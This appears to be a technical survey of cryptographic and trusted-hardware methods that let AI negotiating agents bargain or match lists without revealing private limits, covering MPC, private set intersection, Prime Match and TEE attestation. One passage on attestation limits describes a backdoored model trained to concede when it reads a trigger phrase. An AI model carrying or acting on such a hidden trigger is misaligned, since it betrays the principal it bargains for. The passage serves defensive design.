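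Although many cryptographers took this to mean that two parties could compute almost nothing of interest fairly, *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell, 2008) showed that they can fairly compare two numbers, among other functions. Adapted to the running example, the protocol begins with an ordinary secure computation that gives each agent a set of locked results, one for every price from 0 to 127. Each agent needs the other's help to unlock its results. The agents then count upwards through the prices, and at each price the seller's agent unlocks its result first. Each agent's results are all blank except the one at its own limit, which contains the answer.

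The seller's agent therefore learns "yes" at 100. If it quits there, the buyer's agent is still waiting for 120 and, under the rules, concludes "yes". This is correct because a buyer still waiting when the count stops at 100 must have a limit of at least 100. If the buyer's agent learns its answer and quits first, the seller's limit must be higher, so the seller's agent correctly concludes "no". An agent that quits before reaching its own limit gains no more than it could have by entering a false limit.

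Fairness of this kind takes one round of messages per possible price. At 50 milliseconds a round, 128 prices take about six seconds, but a million prices take about 14 hours. When prices are fine-grained, the principals would do better to round them to coarser steps for this check, or to require a deposit that a party loses by quitting. They could also add parties, because protocols in which most parties are honest can guarantee that everyone gets the answer.

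### Secret sharing, and a market that ran on it

With three or more parties, designers often use secret sharing instead of a garbled circuit. Each party splits its secret into random-looking pieces, called shares, and distributes them so that no holder can learn anything from its own piece. Suppose the limit of 120 is the combined budget of three companies buying jointly, which can pay 40, 35 and 45 and do not want to show each other these figures. They agree that sums wrap around to 0 at 128. Each company picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its budget.

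| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's budget of 40 | 17 | 90 | 61 |
| B's budget of 35 | 100 | 5 | 58 |
| C's budget of 45 | 77 | 64 | 32 |
| Total, wrapped at 128 | 66 | 31 | 23 |

Each company adds up the column it holds and announces only the total. The three totals, 66, 31 and 23, sum to 120. Company A has seen one share of B's budget and one of C's, both of which are random numbers. It can still subtract its own 40 from 120 and learn that the others have 80 between them, as it could with an ideal intermediary.

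Addition needs no messages until the end, but multiplication does. In a method that Beaver published in 1991, the parties prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product in advance. To multiply two secrets, x and y, they reveal only x − a and y − b, which look random, and then use the identity

xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

to turn their shares into shares of xy. Every multiplication uses up one prepared set. Multiplications that depend on each other also need successive rounds of messages, whereas a garbled circuit needs the same few messages however long the computation is. Secret sharing therefore suits tasks that consist mostly of addition, on a fast network. A comparison is more awkward, because it has to work on individual digits and each AND is a multiplication.

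*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen et al., 2009) describes a real market in which Danish sugar-beet farmers used secret sharing in January 2008. The farmers held contracts to supply Danisco, Denmark's only sugar processor, and needed a way to trade them after the European Union cut its support for sugar. A bid shows how profitable a farm is, and the farmers did not want Danisco to see that because it also negotiated with them. Their own association was not neutral either, since some of them owed it money.

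Danisco, the association and the research project that built the system therefore ran one server each. About 1,200 farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of up to 4,000 prices, and their computers split every figure into shares for the three servers. The servers added up supply and demand without seeing any single bid, then searched for the price at which the two met. Because demand falls and supply rises as the price goes up, they could halve the price range at each step and needed only about twelve comparisons. The computation took about half an hour, and the farmers traded contracts for about 25,000 tonnes. They had to trust that no two of the three server operators would pool their shares, which was plausible because Danisco and the association had opposing interests. Two AI agents meeting for the first time would have to find server operators with a similar reason not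 to collude.

### Bargaining over several issues

Most sales involve more than a price, and the parties may gain by trading a later delivery for a longer warranty. The agents then have to search for a good package of terms as well as test whether one exists. *Secure and Scalable Protocols for Multiple Issues Negotiations* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2010) proposed an early private method for this kind of bargaining. The protocol hides how much each agent values a package, but every agent sees each package considered and whether the search moves to it, which can reveal something about the other agents' values. For example, if the search rejects a change worth 3 to one of two agents, that agent can infer that the other would have lost at least 3.

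*Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, KICSS 2025 proceedings) models a negotiation as a choice of which items to include in an agreement. Each item uses part of a shared budget, and each agent has a private value for it. The goal is to find the package of items with the highest total value within the budget. The entire search runs under MPC, and only the final package and its total value are revealed.

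They tested two search methods. Hill climbing starts from a random package, adds or removes one random item, keeps the change if the total value rises, and repeats. It can get stuck on a package that no single change improves. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse package to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on. The usual acceptance rule requires division and an exponential function, which are both slow under MPC, so the researchers compared a secret random number with a preset threshold instead.

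With 17 agents and at most 100 search steps, fully private simulated annealing took 10,659 seconds (nearly three hours) and generated about 2.3 terabytes of traffic. A version with the weaker privacy of Fujita and colleagues took 677 seconds and generated 71 gigabytes. All the parties ran on one laptop, so these times exclude sending data over a real network. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would add about five hours.

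The researchers conclude that generating random numbers and updating arrays, the stored lists that describe the packages, take the most time. Their timings support this for random numbers, which took 33% of the measured time with two agents and 70% with 16. The parties have to generate these numbers jointly so that no party knows them in advance. Array updates are slow because the program has to process every entry, since changing only one would reveal which item it had switched. But in all four group sizes that the researchers timed in detail, proposing a new package took longer than updating the arrays (11% against 8% with 16 agents). Calculating the agents' values, the subject of the negotiation, took about 5%.

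The detailed timings that Sakuma and colleagues report seem to grow faster than the rate they suggest, which is roughly the square of the number of agents. Between 8 and 16 agents, the time for the measured steps rose from about 500 to about 7,500 seconds, a fifteenfold increase where a square law would give a fourfold one. Generating random numbers accounts for about 73% of the increase, but the other steps together also took about six times as long, so a better way of generating random numbers would remove only part of it. For now, the method is realistic for a few agents that can wait hours and have a short list of options they can value in numbers.

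### Why free conversation does not fit

AI agents usually negotiate in ordinary language, which is hard to process with a circuit. Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that cryptographic methods require the function to be written as a circuit, which limits them to tasks such as comparisons, thresholds and exact matches. Nobody knows how to write a small circuit that decides whether a warranty clause makes up for a late delivery. The parties must also fix the circuit's size before they start, but a conversation has no fixed length, and each reply depends on the last.

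In principle, the parties could run a language model inside the protocol, because a model is a very long but fixed calculation. Most of it consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which cryptography handles fairly well. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that the small steps between the multiplications, such as turning scores into proportions, are the difficult part. These steps take little time in ordinary computing but account for most of the overhead under cryptography, because they are not simple sums and products.

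Many of the newest systems use homomorphic encryption, a relative of MPC in which a server computes on encrypted data and only the holder of the key can read the result. The server can multiply each encrypted value only a limited number of times before having to refresh the value, which is slow. Encrypted data also takes up a lot of memory. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cerium* that Llama-3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, would need 112 terabytes without compression. Their method shrinks this more than a hundredfold.

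### How slow is an encrypted language model?

Duddu and He say that cryptographic inference takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). For language models that write text, they cite figures of about five and eight minutes per token, from systems that first appeared in 2023 and around 2024. Several newer systems are faster.

Jayashankar and colleagues, and You, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *TurboFHE*, speed up prompt processing by spreading the work over several graphics processors (GPUs). *Cachemir* (2026) and *ROSETTA* (2026) focus on the next stage, in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. Most such systems need the client to take part after every token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, avoid this by keeping the whole loop encrypted on the server, but this makes generation much slower.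 The table also includes SIGMA, a 2024 system in which two servers compute on shares using keys prepared in advance.

| Source | Model | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, on SIGMA | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 23–38 s per pass | Leaves out preparing and sending 255–419 GB of keys per query |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 21.6 s to read a 128-token prompt | Eight GPUs; no further tokens |
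| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 43 s to read the prompt | Several GPUs; no further tokens |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | 97 s per token | One GPU; estimated from timings of separate parts |
| *ROSETTA* | Three models, up to Llama-3-8B | 78–408 s per token | GPU; leaves out reading the prompt |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 544 s per token | One GPU; reading the prompt takes another 4,630 s |

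"Hundreds of seconds" is therefore still right for some current systems but too high for the fastest, which need about 20 to 100 seconds for a step. The lowest figures leave out substantial time, including the time needed to send SIGMA's single-use keys. Sending 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys over a 9.4-gigabit network would take four to six minutes, which brings the total back to hundreds of seconds. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made this type of system 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and its keys 20 to 24% smaller, but these gains are too small to change the overall conclusion. The table does not rank the systems, because few published results are comparable. Das and colleagues compared 62 systems in pairs and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs had published results under matching conditions.

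At 97 seconds per token, a 100-token message takes 2.7 hours, and a negotiation of ten such messages takes more than a day. The model would also be a weak negotiator by current standards. According to Das and colleagues, the largest conventional model run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. They project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take between two minutes and several hours per token.

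Security is also an obstacle, because 55 of the 62 systems assume honest-but-curious parties and only four protect against malicious ones. Jayashankar and colleagues state that their system keeps the query secret but does not guarantee a correct result. If the model ran on the seller's computer, the seller could return whatever answer suited them.

Small models built for secure computation can run quickly. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a two-party system that predicts in under 10 milliseconds whether a secret drug molecule will bind to a publicly known protein. The model does most of its complex processing on the protein and keeps the operations on the secret molecule as simple as possible. The system still assumes honest-but-curious parties and a trusted dealer who hands out random numbers in advance. Negotiating agents could divide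 their work in a similar way. Each principal's language model would read documents and weigh options on the principal's own machine, and only a few numbers summarizing its conclusions would enter the protocol.

### Using MPC only to give the orders

*Secure Agents* (Khambhati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for computations too large for MPC. Its "secure agent" is a phantom identity, a user of cloud services whom the parties control jointly and none can control alone, rather than an AI system. The parties use a form of MPC that withstands malicious behaviour to send instructions to a cloud service in this identity's name, and no party sees the secret details in those instructions. The cloud then runs the computation at ordinary speed. The researchers used this approach to build Flexroom, a shared workspace in which organisations can analyse their combined data.

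Two negotiating principals could use such an identity to rent a machine that neither of them can log in to, load an agreed language model and both sets of documents, and release only the agreed answer. The cryptographic overhead comes from issuing the commands, so it is small relative to a long computation. But cryptography no longer hides the secrets while the model processes them, so the principals have to run the model inside a TEE or trust the cloud provider not to look.

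## Finding a match between private lists

Before two agents can bargain over a price, they have to find out whether one side has what the other wants. But a list of wants or holdings can be as sensitive as a price limit. If a fund announces that it wants a million shares of one company, the price will probably rise before it can buy them. Private set intersection lets the agents compare their lists and learn only which entries match.

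Agents can find matches by exchanging hashes of their entries, but this can expose the lists to guessing. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking number, always the same one for the same text. Anyone can therefore hash a guess and check whether the result is in the other side's list. A single graphics card can do this for all ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers within seconds. *Privacy and data balkanization* (Huberman and Hogg, 2021) mentions such dictionary attacks as a known weakness of matching records by their hashes. PSI prevents them by adding secret keys.

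### Masking each entry twice

A simple form of PSI uses the math behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret. Each agent picks a secret exponent and masks its entries by raising their hashes to that power. The method works because applying the two exponents in either order gives the same result, so (hᵃ)ᵇ equals (hᵇ)ᵃ.

In a toy example, the agents work modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Both lists contain "cloud storage", which hashes to 4. The buyer's secret exponent is 3 and the seller's is 7. The buyer's agent computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. The seller's agent computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and sends the remainder, 8. Each agent then raises the number it received to its own exponent. The seller's agent turns 18 into 6 and the buyer's agent turns 8 into 6. The equal results show that the entries match.

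Each side also has an entry that the other lacks:

| Entry | Who has it | Hash | Masked once | Masked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Both | 4 | 18 by the buyer, 8 by the seller | 6 |
| Translation | Buyer | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Payroll | Seller | 13 | 9 | 16 |

The seller's agent sends back the buyer's entries masked twice, as 6 and 2. The buyer's agent compares them with the seller's twice-masked entries, 6 and 16, and finds one match. It cannot work out which entry the 16 stands for, because testing a guess such as "payroll" requires the seller's exponent.

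With numbers this small, the seller's agent could easily cheat. It knows that "cloud storage" hashes to 4 and has received an 18, so it can try 4¹, 4² and 4³ to find the buyer's exponent. It can then mask "translation", get 3, and see that the buyer has this entry too. Real systems therefore use primes of about 3,000 bits, or elliptic-curve groups with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, in which the best known attack on ordinary computers takes around 2¹²⁸ steps. A large group also prevents false matches, which would be common with so few possible hashes.

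Elliptic-curve entries take 32 bytes each. Matching two lists of a million entries each would take about 96 megabytes of messages and a few minutes of computing on each side.

Both agents still learn how long the other's list is, unless the lists are padded with random entries. The buyer's agent also learns which of its entries matched. If the seller's agent shuffles the buyer's entries before returning them, the buyer's agent learns only how many matched. Each session needs new exponents, because an entry masked with an old exponent would look the same as before, and the other agent could see what had changed in the list.

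This basic version assumes honest-but-curious parties. A malicious seller could hide a match by returning a random number in place of one of the buyer's entries.

Huberman and Hogg describe a version of the method for larger groups. Each list travels round a ring, every party adds its own exponent, and the parties then compare the fully masked lists. Huberman and Hogg point out that two colluding neighbours cannot recover the exponent of the party between them. The neighbours can still pool what they learn from the matches.

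### A price check disguised as a list

Huberman and Hogg also apply this masking to price limits, in a proposal they call transaction discovery. Combining data from several organisations may require regulatory approval in several countries, so the parties want to know early whether a deal is possible. The seller lists its limit r along with 5r, 10r, 15r and so on, and the buyer enters a single bid. Both sides mask their numbers, and a match means the bid is at least r. Huberman and Hogg say the buyer does not learn r.

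The list misses most workable deals. In the running example it would contain 100, 500 and 1,000, so the buyer's 120 would match nothing. The seller can fix this by listing every price it would accept, from 100 to 127, so that 120 matches the 21st entry.

But if the list is in order, the position of the match reveals the seller's limit. The buyer counts back 20 places from 120 to 100. The original list has the same flaw, since a bid of 1,000 that matches the third entry, 10r, shows that r is 100. Shuffling the list hides the position, but the list's length still reveals the limit, because only a seller with a limit of 100 would have exactly 28 acceptable prices. The seller must therefore also pad the list to 128 entries.

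The prices need hashing too, because masking alone preserves multiplication. In the original list, the buyer can divide the masked 5r by the masked r to get a masked 5, and the masked 10r by the masked 5r to get a masked 2. Since 100 = 2 × 2 × 5 × 5, it can multiply these to get a masked 100, then compare that with the first entry to confirm the seller's limit. Huberman and Hogg's written description includes neither hashing nor shuffling.

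With all three repairs, the buyer learns only yes or no, but the seller must send one entry for every possible price. For a million prices, the seller sends 32 megabytes, compared with 640 bytes of tables for the garbled circuit described earlier.

Lin and Tzeng published a much shorter encoding in 2005. The buyer writes its limit of 120 in binary, 1111000, and lists every opening string that ends in 1: 1, 11, 111 and 1111. The seller subtracts 1 from its limit of 100 to get 99, or 1100011. For each 0, it lists the digits up to that point with the 0 changed to a 1, which gives 111, 1101 and 11001. The lists share an entry exactly when the buyer's limit is at least the seller's, and neither list needs more than seven entries.

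Here too, learning which entry matches reveals more than a plain yes. The buyer can infer from the shared entry, 111, that 99 begins with 110, so the seller's limit must lie between 97 and 112. That leaves 16 candidates, compared with 121 after a plain yes. The agents should therefore pad these lists and use the shuffled version of PSI, which reveals only the number of matches.

### Prime Match and the crossing of share orders

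Stock traders have long wanted to find a counterpart without announcing their orders. Dark pools are trading venues that hide orders from the market but not from the venue's operator. *SoK*, a survey of private order matching (Arote, Saiz and Kiffer, 2026), cites American enforcement cases in which operators abused this access. At one firm, ITG, a secret trading desk used live feeds of customers' orders.

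J.P. Morgan sent selected clients a daily list of stocks it wanted to buy or sell, which partly reflected those clients' recent trades. Some clients asked the bank to leave their trades out, which reduced the number of possible matches. *Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues, 2023) describes the MPC system that the bank built to replace the list. The system can match a client's orders with the bank's inventory, or with another client's orders through the bank. The price of each stock is fixed in advance, so the system only has to compare quantities.

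Each client enters an amount to buy and an amount to sell for every stock in a common set of 1,000 to 5,000, with 0 for any it does not want to trade. Because everyone fills in the whole set, the length of a client's list reveals nothing. If one client wants to buy 100 shares and another wants to sell 200, the system returns the smaller number, 100, and they trade that many. The seller then knows that the buyer wanted exactly 100, while the buyer knows only that the seller wanted to sell at least 100.

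To compare two quantities, the clients split the binary digits into secret shares and exchange these in encrypted messages. Working from the highest digit down, they compute 1 + a − b + t for each position, where a and b are the two clients' digits and t is a running total that stays at 0 until the digits first differ. After each position, they multiply a − b by 4 the first time, then by 8, 16 and so on, and add the result to t. They list the value computed for each position, followed by the final value of t. For 5 (101) and 6 (110), the list is 1, 0, −6 and 8. The list contains a 0 only if the first quantity is no larger than the second.

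Each client can do these sums on its own secret shares, because they involve only addition and multiplication by public numbers. The clients then shuffle the results in the same way, multiply each by a random number and send their shares to the bank. The bank combines the shares and looks for a 0. The other results are random and reveal nothing about the quantities.

Prime Match protects against malicious clients but assumes an honest-but-curious bank. Clients commit to their quantities when they register, and must later prove, without revealing the quantities, that they have not changed them. The bank could cheat by posing as the other client, because clients communicate only through it and cannot verify each other's identity. Polychroniadou and colleagues argue that a highly regulated bank would not risk its reputation, but regulation did not prevent the abuse in the ITG case.

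Even an honest bank learns more than the matches. In the version for several clients, it receives the smaller quantity for each pair and learns which client entered it. If that quantity is 0 and the other is not, the bank can infer that the other client has an order in that stock and whether it is to buy or sell, but not its size. Of the 22 other systems that Arote and colleagues surveyed, all but KickBucket, which hides real orders among dummies, reveal to some participant that an order exists. Across the 22 systems, the detail most often exposed is the order's direction.

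False orders are costly because the bank executes every match immediately. A client could still probe cheaply by ordering one share of each of thousands of stocks, since it would have to trade only the few that matched. A minimum order size would make this more expensive.

In tests with two clients, the system handled about ten stocks a second. The production version took 137 seconds to match two clients' orders for 1,000 stocks against the bank's inventory, and 22 minutes for 5,000. Matching starts every half hour, so the longest lists use most of that time. Matching clients with each other requires a separate run for every pair, or 45 runs for ten clients and 1,770 for 60. Even so, the researchers estimate that a garbled circuit would need about 30 times as much data per stock, because it would also have to check each quantity against the client's commitment.

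The bank showed a prototype to almost 20 hedge funds before building the product. In the conference talk *Prime Match*, Polychroniadou (2023) lists the funds' conditions, which included that the system run in a web browser, that they deal only with the bank, and that outsiders review the method. The system, also called Prime Match, went live in September 2021. Polychroniadou, Cipriani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Atlas-X Equity Financing* but do not say whether the bank was still using it, and its current status is unclear. The paper presents Atlas-X, which publishes the bank's list with random noise added, so clients do not have to take part in a protocol. By 2024, Atlas-X had been live for two years in the United States, Europe and Asia.

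### When the entries are easy to guess

The main weakness of PSI is that a party can enter items it does not have. If a seller's list contains stocks from a market of 5,000, a buyer can enter all 5,000 names and learn the seller's entire list. The risk depends on how many entries are possible and how easy they are to guess. Product categories, postcodes and company names are easy to guess, while random 128-bit account numbers are practically impossible to guess.

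PSI is still much safer than exchanging hashes, because the buyer's agent cannot test a guess without the seller's exponent. Every guess has to go through the seller's agent, which can count the guesses. This protection matters more as AI agents start to use these tools, because they can easily repeat a query thousands of times. Silence Laboratories' *Introducing AP3* presents an open protocol that adds secure computation, including PSI, to Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between AI agents.

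One defence is to accept only certified entries, each signed by a trusted issuer. This stops invented entries, but the issuer may learn what is on the list, and a data broker with millions of genuine records could still test many of them against the other party's list. It also does little for wish lists, because nobody can certify a wish or a price limit.

The parties can instead cap the size of each list. With a cap of 50, a buyer would need 100 sessions to cover all 5,000 stocks, and the seller could refuse further sessions long before that. The cap also shuts out honest parties with long lists. The cap protects the list as a whole much better than any single entry, because a rival needs only one guess to learn whether a particular company is a customer.

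A rival can still test a guess when the protocol reveals only the number of matches. It enters the company's name along with 49 made-up ones, and a count of one confirms the guess. If the protocol instead reveals only whether at least ten entries match, a rival that already knows nine matches can enter those nine and add its guess. Counts and thresholds therefore work best with certified entries, which make it harder to fill a list with names chosen for the attack. As with price limits, the parties also need to restrict repeated questions.

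### Matching by meaning

Exact matching fails if the buyer writes "cloud storage" and the seller writes "data hosting", because the two phrases have unrelated hashes. Even "cloud storage" and "cloud-storage" have unrelated hashes. Agents can remove differences in spelling and punctuation before matching. They can also have their language models translate each entry into a code from a shared catalogue, so that both phrases become the same code. This keeps the cryptography simple, but the models may choose different codes for the same service. It is also far easier to guess entries by trying every code in a catalogue of 10,000 than to guess free text.

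Fuzzy matching counts two entries as a match if they are similar enough. Methods that compare spelling can link "Jon Smith" with "John Smith", but not "cloud storage" with "data hosting". Other methods can compare meanings by using a language model to turn each phrase into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The protocol then has to measure how close the embeddings are without revealing them.

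Fuzzy matching takes far more work than testing for equality. For two lists of 1,000 entries, Diffie–Hellman PSI needs about 4,000 exponentiations in total. A direct fuzzy comparison has to check a million pairs, which takes 384 million multiplications on secret values if each embedding has 384 numbers. Sorting similar embeddings into shared groups first would reduce the number of pairs, but some true matches would end up in different groups and be missed. Duddu and He say that high overheads limit the practical use of cryptographic methods for matching similar records.

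Fuzzy matching also makes it easier to guess what is on the other party's list, because a party can use one entry to test for everything close to it. A stricter threshold reduces both these leaks and false matches, but misses more genuine matches.

Some matches depend on context that a similarity score may not capture. In an example from Duddu and He, one party's list of suspicious bank accounts includes an account with deposits just under $10,000, and another's includes one whose deposits are split to stay below a threshold. The parties want to learn that both lists contain this type of activity without identifying the accounts. Duddu and He give this task to a language model inside a TEE.

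## Setting up a sealed session on trusted hardware

Bargaining over a whole contract requires a language model, as does matching lists by meaning, and current cryptography is too slow to run a good one. The principals can instead negotiate in a sealed session, which runs inside a TEE and releases only a result in an agreed form. Suppose the buyer and seller in the running example also want to settle a delivery date and a warranty, and each has confidential documents showing what those terms are worth to it. Their agents read the documents and bargain on a machine run by a third company, the host, which neither side fully trusts.

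### Agreeing on what will run

Shumailov and colleagues say the parties must first agree on the model, the prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. In this example, the output could be "no deal" or a price from 0 to 127, a delivery week from 1 to 12 and a warranty of one, two or three years. That makes 4,609 possible results, so one result can carry at most about 12 bits, while a page of free text could carry thousands. Twelve bits are still enough to leak a price limit, so the principals also need controls on the model that chooses the result.

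Without this agreement the later checks are pointless, because a principal can recognise the right program only by comparing it with one it has already approved. Approval means reading the source code and confirming that the running version comes from it. IPTF, a group that works on privacy for institutions using the Ethereum blockchain, describes a test system with a deterministic build, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can therefore rebuild the program and compare hashes. If the build varied between computers, a principal who had read the source code could not tell whether the host was running a different program.

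The host then loads the program into a TEE, and the processor hashes what is loaded. This hash does not cover anything loaded later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a cloud system in which two different applications started later on the same protected machine would have the same attestation. The approved program therefore has to hash the language model and add the result to a signed statement, as Duddu and He do in their prototype. Otherwise, the host could swap in a model trained to favour the seller.

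### Checking the attestation

Before sending any secrets, each principal asks the TEE for an attestation. In simplified form it is:

attestation = Sign(program hash, fresh random number, hash of the channel key)

Ordinary software on each principal's computer should check the attestation, because a language model might accept a false assurance that the session is secure.

The program hash must match the one the principals agreed on. A principal that skips this check might accept a genuine TEE running a program that sends the principal's secrets to the other side.

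The random number shows that the attestation is new. Without it, the host could replay one made last month, before it changed the program. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, stresses that the number must come from the party checking the attestation. If the machine chose its own, it could prepare an attestation in advance and present it after its software had changed.

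A chain of certificates must link the signature to the chip maker, which vouches for the key in each chip. Otherwise the host could invent a key and sign whatever it liked. The principals are trusting the company at the end of the chain. For Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which IPTF used, that company is Amazon, which also runs the machines. A principal should also check the recorded settings, because many TEEs have a debugging mode that lets the host read their memory.

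### Tying the channel to the attestation

A correct attestation does not protect a principal that sends its secrets to the wrong machine. Suppose the seller can redirect the buyer's network traffic to its own computer. When the buyer asks for an attestation, this computer passes the request to the genuine TEE and returns the genuine reply, so the hash, random number and signature are all correct. The buyer then sends its limit of 120 to the seller's computer, which reads it and forwards it to the TEE. The negotiation proceeds normally, so the buyer notices nothing. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*.

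The program creates an encryption key inside the TEE and puts a hash of that key in the attestation. The buyer uses the key to set up its encrypted channel, so the seller's computer can relay the messages but cannot read them.

This works only while the matching private key stays inside the TEE. If the program uses one key for many sessions, anyone who steals that key can expose all of them. Gu and colleagues therefore attest the temporary key that the server creates for each connection, and hold back the client's data until the check succeeds.

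Several commercial products got this step wrong. They use TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted web connections, which begins with a handshake where two computers agree on keys. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven ways of linking an attestation to the connection during the handshake and proves that all seven allow relay attacks, in which a client accepts an attestation from a different machine. The attacker needs the TEE's temporary private key, which could leak through faulty software or weak random numbers. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys have published security advisories about flaws in this kind of attestation, with severity scores from 6.3 to above 9 out of 10.

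In September 2026 Privasys switched to attesting after the handshake. The attestation can then include a value derived from the secret that the two computers share after the handshake. Sardar recommends this order and knows of no attack on it, but a formal proof of its security is still in progress.

### Bargaining and closing the session

The principals should send their secrets and instructions only at this point. The program should sign a hash of each side's input, as Duddu and He's program does, so that neither side can later claim the session used different documents. It should add a long random number to each input before hashing, so that nobody can recover a price limit by hashing guesses.

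While the agents talk, the program must block every other way for information to leave the session. An agent with web search could give away its principal's deadline in a query, and an ordinary error log could save the whole conversation to the host's disk. The host can also see how long the session takes. Duddu and He point out that longer answers take longer to write, so timing can reveal, for example, how many entries two lists share. Their program always generates the same number of tokens and then removes the padding. A negotiation would also need a fixed length, or the host could tell a quick agreement from a deadlock.

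At the end, the program checks that the result has the agreed form, signs it together with the hashes of the model and inputs, and sends it to both principals. Without the signature, the host could make up a price. The program then destroys the session keys so that someone who breaks into the machine later cannot decrypt any copy of the conversation.

If the model runs on an Nvidia GPU, the program has to clear the GPU's memory itself. Destroying a key erases nothing there because, according to Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge*, the GPU blocks outside access to its memory but does not encrypt it. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 had no mechanism to guarantee that no data remained, so operators had to resort to measures such as switching the power off and on.

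### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation shows that a particular program started on hardware holding a genuine key, but not that the program is correct. If the agreed code has a bug that writes the buyer's limit into an error message, the limit leaks even though every check succeeds.

A hash of the model likewise identifies the model without showing whether it was trained to favor one side. Suppose the seller proposes a model that it has trained to concede whenever it reads a certain phrase. Both principals hash the same file and get the same result, but the buyer's agent still concedes when the seller's agent uses the phrase. The principals can lower this risk by choosing a widely used public model and comparing its hash with the publisher's. Sardar and colleagues argue more broadly that evidence of an agent's technical state does not show that the agent is acting within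 its authority or that anyone can intervene. They would treat attestation as one input in judging both.

A genuine signature also does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, used formal analysis to show that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a different server. The attacker needs the attestation key of only one genuine machine, anywhere in the world, and physical attacks have extracted such keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026) suggests adding proof that the machine belongs to a trusted organisation whose premises are secure enough to rule out physical attacks. IPTF notes that nobody can verify after a session that the operator did not watch it.

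### Keeping the model inside

Many AI agents are small programs that send each step of their work to a language model run by another company. Putting only the small program in a TEE protects very little, because each request contains the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. The model's provider would receive the buyer's limit of 120 and everything the seller's agent had said. The attestation would still be valid, because it covers only the small program. The model must also run inside the session, or in another TEE whose attestation the small program checks before it sends anything.

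To run a model inside the sealed session, the host needs the model's weights, the numbers that result from training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so both principals can test the model beforehand and check its hash. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that full attestation is impractical or impossible without open models and open-source software.

This restriction leaves the agents only a few months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Both indexes measure general ability,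 not bargaining skill. If both agents run on the same model, neither principal has the stronger negotiator, though both may miss a deal that a better model would have found.

A company can also let its closed model run inside a session without revealing the weights. Confidential AI describes a method in which the company encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a server that also runs in a TEE. The server releases the key only to a program whose attestation matches an approved version. The principals can then check the program that runs the model, and a hash can show that the weights have not changed between sessions. They still have to trust what the company says about what the weights are and how it trained them.

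Some closed providers instead run their own attested services. Gu and colleagues mention Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service and Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Such a service can prove that a request reaches protected hardware running a program with a particular hash. If the provider publishes the code, outsiders can check that the program keeps no copy of the request. If the code is secret, the hash shows only whether the program has changed. Apple lets outsiders inspect its software, but it also designs the chips, so customers have to trust one company for both the hardware and the service. No attestation can show that a closed model's output is fair to both sides, which would matter most to a principal bargaining with the provider or one of its partners.

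### What GPU protection costs

Large models need GPUs, so the protected area has to extend beyond the central processor. Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the data that passes between the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that a principal must check two attestations, one from the central processor and one from the GPU. If it checks only the processor's, the program might be sending secrets to an unprotected GPU.

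Duddu and He put the slowdown from TEEs at less than 7%, a figure that goes back to 2024 tests of Nvidia's Hopper chips. On the newer Blackwell chips, the loss of speed depends mostly on the software:

| Source | Chip and conditions | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, four or eight GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% or 3% |
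| Asad and Grunseid | B200, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, steady requests below full capacity | About 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, heavy load, standard software | 13% to nearly 28% |

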